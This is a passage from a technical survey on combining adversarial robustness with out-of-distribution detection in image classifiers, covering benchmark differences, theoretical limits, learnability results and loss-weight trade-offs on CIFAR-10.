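On CIFAR-10, ROSS with fDBD scored 59.1% at 8/255 when familiar images were attacked and 58.8% when unfamiliar ones were. In the HALO experiments, a network trained with TRADES scored 57.6% and 60.8% on the same dataset. Both tests used a ResNet-18 and 40 steps of PGD, and the two methods appear to tie.

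The attacks on TRADES and ROSS were not equivalent. The attack on TRADES targeted the output from which its detector computes the score, while the attack on ROSS targeted only one component of its score. On clean images, ROSS with fDBD scores 86.6% and TRADES 71.9%. But ROSS uses an ordinary network and smooths only the OOD score, so PGD can still change the label of almost any image, whereas the TRADES network labelled 48% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Which method is better depends partly on clean scores and classification accuracy under attack, which a table of AUROCs under attack would omit.

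Perturbation budgets also differ, ranging from 1/255 to 8/255 in tests of robust detection, and some papers limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead. In the table from Stoica and colleagues, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the top-probability detector's score from 57.8% to 3.8%. This 54-point drop is larger than the gap between most published methods, so a weak detector tested at a small budget can easily outscore a strong one tested at a large budget.

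The choice of unfamiliar images has a similar effect, as one would expect if it accounts for a third of the variation in AUROC. An average that includes handwritten digits will usually be higher than one limited to near-OOD photographs. Most evidence about detection under attack comes from images of 32 by 32 pixels, which also limits what the results cover. Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS on ImageNet, but only without attacks, and Krumpl and colleagues ran no attacks. Some papers, like the 2019 work on rotation prediction, take their robust accuracy from one network and their AUROC from another.

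Karunanayake and colleagues called for a shared benchmark to deal with such differences. Parts of one already exist. RobustBench standardises attacks that try to change a model's predicted label, and OpenOOD standardises the image sets for detection. A joint benchmark would need to measure both classification and detection on the same weights, with attacks on familiar images, on unfamiliar images and on both at once. The image sets and attack budgets would be easy to fix in advance, but the attack itself would be much harder because every detector has its own score, and an attack written for one may barely affect another.

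## Can one objective cover both kinds of input?

A perturbed photograph of a cat and an ordinary photograph of a house number can lead to the same failure, a confident wrong answer. Ordinary training includes neither kind of input, so its loss does not control the output on either. This is the main argument for a single objective, and one formula can indeed express both goals:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',t(x))\Big]$$

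Each training image x has a set S(x) of versions that the network must handle and a target t(x) that applies to all of them. For a photograph of a cat, S(x) contains every image within the perturbation budget, and the target is "cat". For a photograph of a sofa used as an outlier, the target is a uniform output. The objective matches unified robustness if the sofa's set contains only the original photograph, and robust OOD detection if the set also contains the perturbed versions.

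The two kinds of input share a formula but differ in two ways. PGD can search the small region around a cat image, but no attack can search all unfamiliar images, so training has to rely on a sample of outliers. The two failures also need opposite corrections, since the network should regain confidence in the right class on the perturbed cat but lose confidence on the house number.

One mechanism is not always simpler to maintain than two. HALO's loss has five terms and three weights, and changing one weight can affect both classification and detection, so a developer would have to retest both. ProoD has a separate detector, which a developer can train on new outliers without changing the classifier.

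### What training on outliers estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what several outlier-based losses would produce with unlimited data and a perfect network. They assume that each input comes either from the familiar distribution, "in", or from the training outliers, "out". A network trained only to tell the two apart would learn

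$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})+p(x\mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})}$$

An extra class for "none of these" yields the same quantity, and energy-based training on outliers ranks images in the same order. Outlier exposure combines it with the class probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

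ProoD builds this formula into its network, whereas outlier exposure arrives at it through training.

The combination can mislead a detector. Suppose a ten-class network receives a blurry photo of a pet that is certainly familiar and equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Its top probability is 0.50. Another image has an even chance of being an outlier, but if it is familiar, it is certainly a cat. Its top probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5/10, or 0.55. A detector that uses the top probability would reject the blurry photo first. A detector that uses p(in | x) would score the photo 1 and the other image 0.5, which ranks them correctly.

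Bitterwolf and colleagues found that these methods perform similarly when trained in the same way. This fits the earlier comparison of losses, where the formula seemed to matter less than the extra images.

They also offer an explanation for the poor results of density models such as Glow. Ranking images by p(x | in) is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from uniform noise, a task that requires little knowledge of how a truck differs from a house number.

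The analysis does not settle what happens on perturbed images. The formula for p(in | x) is undefined for images that neither distribution produces, and an attacker may well find such an image. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training distributions, so it also changes the quantity the network estimates.

### When two inputs are too close

Robustness requires the model's output to stay the same near a familiar image, while detection requires it to change somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar images. These requirements conflict if a familiar image and an unfamiliar one are close enough together.

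Suppose each image is a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change that value by up to 0.2. A familiar image has the value 0.2 and an unfamiliar one has the value 0.5. The attacker can move the familiar image anywhere from 0 to 0.4 and the unfamiliar one anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so both can reach 0.35. Robust OOD detection requires the detector g to accept 0.35 because it is a perturbed familiar image, and also to reject it because it is a perturbed unfamiliar one, which no detector can do.

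The same proof works for images of any size. Let a be familiar and b unfamiliar, at most 2ε apart, and let m be the image halfway between them:

$$m=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \|m-a\|=\|m-b\|=\tfrac12\|a-b\|\le\varepsilon$$

Then g(m) must be both 1 and 0, a contradiction that more data or a better network cannot fix. If the two images are equally common, an attacker who moves both to m forces an error half the time.

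A detector's ranking can fail even more completely. If the familiarity score is 1 minus the pixel value, the familiar image, with a pixel value of 0.2, scores 0.8, and the unfamiliar one, at 0.5, scores 0.5. An attack on both images raises the familiar one's pixel value to 0.4 and lowers the unfamiliar one's to 0.3, so their scores become 0.6 and 0.7. This reverses their order, and AUROC falls from 100% to 0%.

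Unified robustness avoids the conflict because its formula never applies g to a perturbed image. The classifier can output "cat" everywhere from 0 to 0.4 while the detector accepts 0.2 and rejects 0.5. This would work even if the unfamiliar image were at 0.3, inside the cat's range. But at test time, the detector has no information about which images are clean. If it must also accept perturbed cats, the cat and the unfamiliar image have to be more than ε apart, since otherwise an attacker could turn the cat into a copy of the unfamiliar image.

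| Requirement on the detector | Gap needed between familiar and unfamiliar images | At a budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images only (unified robustness) | more than 0 | more than 0 |
| Also accepts perturbed familiar images | more than ε | more than 0.031 |
| Also rejects perturbed unfamiliar images (robust OOD detection) | more than 2ε | more than 0.063 |

### How far apart real images are

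Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.063 that matters here. For house numbers, the minimum is 0.094 once three duplicate or very noisy examples are removed.

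These distances are between classes of the same dataset, not between CIFAR-10 and a set of unfamiliar images. Apart from duplicates, the gaps between datasets are probably large enough too, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and two unrelated photographs need to differ strongly in only one of them to be far apart by this measure. If so, the distance limit explains few of the failures at 8/255, and HALO's AUROC of 48.9% on CIFAR-100 with both sets attacked would need another explanation.

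Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy under perturbations of up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)}{r},\qquad \text{label}=\arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

where X_i contains every possible image of class i. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. The proof would still work if all unfamiliar images formed one more class. In principle, then, one function could label every perturbed cat correctly and reject every perturbed house number, provided the gaps are large enough. To build it this way, though, someone would have to know where all the unfamiliar images lie.

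Existing methods fall far short of this ideal even for classification. In the same study, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The study therefore attributes the shortfall to poor generalisation rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cautions that a network may be unable to learn a robust classifier from data even when one exists and ordinary learning reaches perfect test accuracy.

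### Perturbations that change the right answer

Distances between the images in a dataset can also be misleading, because other images lie between them. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images of different classes were 0.737 apart. But in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed what people saw with much smaller perturbations. Human raters gave a new label to 21% of the digits altered by an automated method with perturbations of up to 0.3, and to 88% of those edited by hand with perturbations of up to 0.4.

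An invariance adversarial example is an image edited so that its true label changes but the network's answer does not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. One network had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The guarantee was valid but applied to the original labels.

The underlying problem is that pixel distance does not match human perception. Suppose the smallest change that turns a cat into something else has size ε*, while a larger change, such as brightening the whole picture, leaves it a cat. If the training budget is below ε*, the network may still misclassify the brightened cat. If the budget is above ε*, the network is trained to classify an image as "cat" when it no longer shows one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this flaw is as hard as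 solving the classification task.

Their formal definition covers only changes from one class to another, but the argument also applies to changes that take an image out of every class. If we fade a cat into a sofa in 100 equal steps, no pixel value changes by more than 0.01 per step, yet at some step the right answer changes from "cat" to "none of these". Robust OOD detection at 8/255 therefore cannot succeed on every conceivable unfamiliar image, only on test sets with no images near the boundary between the known classes and everything else.

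It is less clear how much this matters at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also found that the excessive stability extended beyond the training budget. Digit classifiers trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on label-changing perturbations of 0.3 or more. If the same holds for photographs, adversarial training could make a network accept unfamiliar images well outside the training budget. That would fit the weaker detection seen in robust ResNet-50 networks, but experiments on digits cannot establish its cause.

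### Rejecting an attacked image instead of labelling it

CCAT and Prior Networks treat perturbed images as inputs to reject, which makes adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection look more alike. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computation, letting a model reject perturbed images instead of requiring the right label at most doubles the size of perturbation it can withstand.

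A classifier that can also reject inputs succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. From any such classifier, one can build another that has no reject option and is at least as robust at ε/2 as the original is at ε. The new classifier repeats any label the original gives. If the original rejects an input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the original accepts, and uses the original's label for that image.

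In a one-pixel example, the clean image of a cat has the value 0.5 and the budget ε is 0.2. The original system outputs "cat" from 0.45 to 0.55 and rejects everything else between 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker with half the budget moves the image to 0.6, which the original system rejects. The new classifier searches from 0.5 to 0.7, finds accepted values between 0.5 and 0.55, and labels the image "cat". The search always finds an accepted value because the clean image is within range. Any value it finds is also within ε of the clean image, where the original system never gives a wrong label.

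The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Its accuracy on clean images can fall as low as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

Both constructions are impractical, because an exact search around an image is intractable for a neural network. But they need no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits current robust classifiers more than computation does. The theorem is therefore useful for testing published claims. He applied it to 14 detection defences, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

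One of the 12 was a 2018 "unified" framework by Lee and co-authors for detecting both OOD and adversarial inputs. Its CIFAR-10 results implied at least 81% robust accuracy with rejection at 20/255, and therefore a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the detector, which probably explains the excess. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. The best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

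The theorem covers only perturbed images from known classes, so it gives no reason to think that rejecting a clean house number is as hard as classifying a perturbed cat. A method that flags both can therefore be good at rejecting house numbers even if the results claimed for it on perturbed cats are implausible.

### Learning from familiar images alone

Knowing that a good detector exists does not help much if it cannot be learned from the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied training with labelled familiar images and no outliers. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, as its training set grows, gets as close as desired to the best model in a given family for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

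They combine the two kinds of error with a weight α, the share of unfamiliar inputs:

$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

A necessary condition for learnability is

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for all }\alpha\in[0,1)$$

where inf stands for the lowest error that the family can approach. The condition holds only if the family can come close to the best result on both kinds of input at once.

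Overlap between the distributions breaks the condition. Suppose the one known class has pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, and unfamiliar values are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1. A model that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar images, so the right-hand side is 0. But the range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains a third of each distribution, so no model can avoid errors on both. Accepting values in that range adds α/3 to the error, and rejecting them adds (1 − α)/3. With equal shares, the lowest possible error is 1/6. The better choice depends on α, which is not known from the training data.

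Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect every possible unfamiliar distribution if the model family has limited capacity and accepts infinitely many inputs. For models based on fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has 7,399 digits, so the result offers little practical assurance.

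The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds similar results for AUROC and covers the more realistic case of a finite number of familiar distributions. In that case, detection is learnable, as measured by error, exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each familiar distribution, there must be one model that is nearly optimal both on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection can be learnable for images, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

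These theorems do not cover attacks, but an attack can create the overlap that causes the problem. For example, suppose familiar inputs have values from 0 to 0.4 and unfamiliar inputs have values from 0.6 to 1. An attack that can shift each value by up to 0.15 extends these ranges to 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, so they overlap between 0.45 and 0.55.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a less pessimistic conclusion by relaxing the guarantee. They let the required sample size depend on the case (non-uniform learnability), whereas uniform learnability requires one size to be enough for every case. They show that this turns several of the negative results into positive ones, and they provide algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable.

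### The effect of uniform targets on noisy images

Training on outliers adds information that these theorems exclude, but it can create a conflict of its own. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, studied what happens to familiar images under a covariate shift, such as fog or noise, when training pushes the output on unfamiliar images towards uniform. Their lower bound on the cross-entropy loss for the shifted images can be written as

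$$\text{loss on shifted images}\;\ge\; C-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}[U\,\|\,p]\big]^{1/2}-2d$$

The expectation is over unfamiliar images, and C is a constant that depends on the model family and the data. The term d is large if two networks in the family can agree on unfamiliar images but disagree on shifted familiar ones. As training drives the outputs on unfamiliar images towards a uniform distribution, the divergence approaches 0 and the bound rises. A network trained to be less confident on images of house numbers may therefore also become less confident on images of trucks in fog.

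The bound does not show how large the effect must be. A very flexible family could have a d so large that the bound is useless, although Zhang and colleagues argue that some unfamiliar images always resemble shifted familiar ones. The bound also concerns loss, which can rise without any change in accuracy. If a ten-class network assigns 19% probability to the right class and 9% to each of the others, it still picks the correct label, but its loss is high, at 1.66.

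Their experiments do show a drop in accuracy. The table gives results in percent for CIFAR-10, with downsampled ImageNet photographs as the training outliers and Gaussian noise as the shift.

| Training on outliers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| Towards uniform probabilities | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| Towards high energy | 96.1 | 79.0 | 3.6 |
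| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |

Training a model to give outliers high energy does not have to flatten the class probabilities. In the ideal solution that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived, those probabilities are exactly those of an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to gradient descent, which lowers each logit in proportion to its class probability. With logits of (5, 1, 0), it lowers the top logit about 55 times as much as the next one, so the probabilities become more even during training.

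The conflict nearly disappears on ImageNet-200. Pushing the model's predictions on outliers towards uniform lowered accuracy on noisy images only from 74.8% to 74.7%, but it also improved detection much less, with FPR95 falling from 58.2% to 53.6%.

### Separating the kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled uncertainty learning, DUL, is their proposed remedy. Like a prior network, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but it does not push the class probabilities on outliers towards uniform. It starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it. In simplified form, the loss on an outlier is

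$$\lambda\max(0,\,h_0+m-h)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,p_0]$$

Here h is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, h₀ is its value before fine-tuning, and m is the desired increase. The other term keeps the class probabilities p close to their original values p₀.

For example, DUL might change the concentrations for a photograph of a sofa from (60, 30, 10) to (6, 3, 1). The class probabilities remain 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the total uncertainty stays at 0.90. Knowledge uncertainty rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so data uncertainty has to fall from 0.89 to 0.81. A detector based on knowledge uncertainty can now flag the photograph, even though its top probability is still 0.6.

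The main tests use noise rather than adversarial attacks. An adversarially perturbed cat image is also a shifted familiar image, so the same conflict could in principle affect it. This isn't inevitable, since HALO pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform without losing accuracy under AutoAttack. The likely reason is that HALO also trains the network to keep its predictions on familiar images when they are perturbed. The networks in the table were not trained to do this for noisy images.

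It is less obvious whether a perturbed image of a cat belongs under data uncertainty or knowledge uncertainty. It fits data uncertainty poorly, since a person sees a clear cat and no overlap between classes. Knowledge uncertainty fits better, because training on perturbed images reduces the errors. But a perturbation that fools one network may be harmless to another, whereas a house number is unfamiliar to any network trained on CIFAR-10. Errors on perturbed images therefore depend on the network's learned weights as well as on the data. Zhang and colleagues list a third category, model uncertainty, for doubt about the weights that remains after training on finite data, and adversarial inputs arguably belong partly there.

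Separating the kinds of uncertainty removes one conflict from the training loss, but an attacker can still target the resulting score, as uncertainty attacks did with earlier Dirichlet models.

### A weighted sum is still a choice

Most of the methods that aim at both goals minimise a sum such as

$$L=L_{\text{familiar}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

This is a single number, but λ determines how much loss on familiar images is acceptable for a given improvement on unfamiliar ones. The table shows invented losses for three networks, with the lowest sum in each column in bold.

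| Network | Loss on perturbed familiar images | Loss on unfamiliar images | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.50 | **1.30** | 2.50 | 8.50 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.58 | **2.30** | 5.90 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.75 | **5.75** |

Each network is the best for some value of λ. The right choice depends on how often attacks and unfamiliar images will occur and how serious each error is, neither of which is in the training data. If one network had the lowest loss in both columns, λ would not matter. The condition from Fang and colleagues describes this situation for clean inputs.

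A developer can compare choices of λ by training the same method with many values and plotting the two results against each other as a trade-off curve. Zhang and colleagues did this for noise and OOD detection on CIFAR-10, varying how strongly they pushed the model's predictions on outliers towards uniform. Both results are error rates in percent.

| Weight on the outlier term | Error on noisy familiar images | FPR95 on unfamiliar images |
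|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.0005 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.005 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

The smallest weight improves FPR95 by almost 27 points but lowers accuracy by four. Raising the weight a thousandfold lowers accuracy by another five points and improves FPR95 by less than three more. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact values, because the main experiment reports a 27.4% error on noisy images for the same method, supposedly under the same settings.

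For unified robustness, the curve would plot accuracy under AutoAttack against FPR95 on clean unfamiliar images. For robust OOD detection, it would use FPR95 under attack instead. A new method improves on an old one if its curve is better over the range that matters. With only one point per method, an apparent improvement may just reflect a different λ.

Varying λ can also miss useful compromises. Suppose a fourth network, D, has losses of 1.7 and 0.85. No other network beats it on both losses, but it never has the lowest sum, because its sum is lower than B's only if λ is above 6 and lower than C's only if λ is below 3. A developer who wants D's balance would have to set a limit on one loss and minimise the other.
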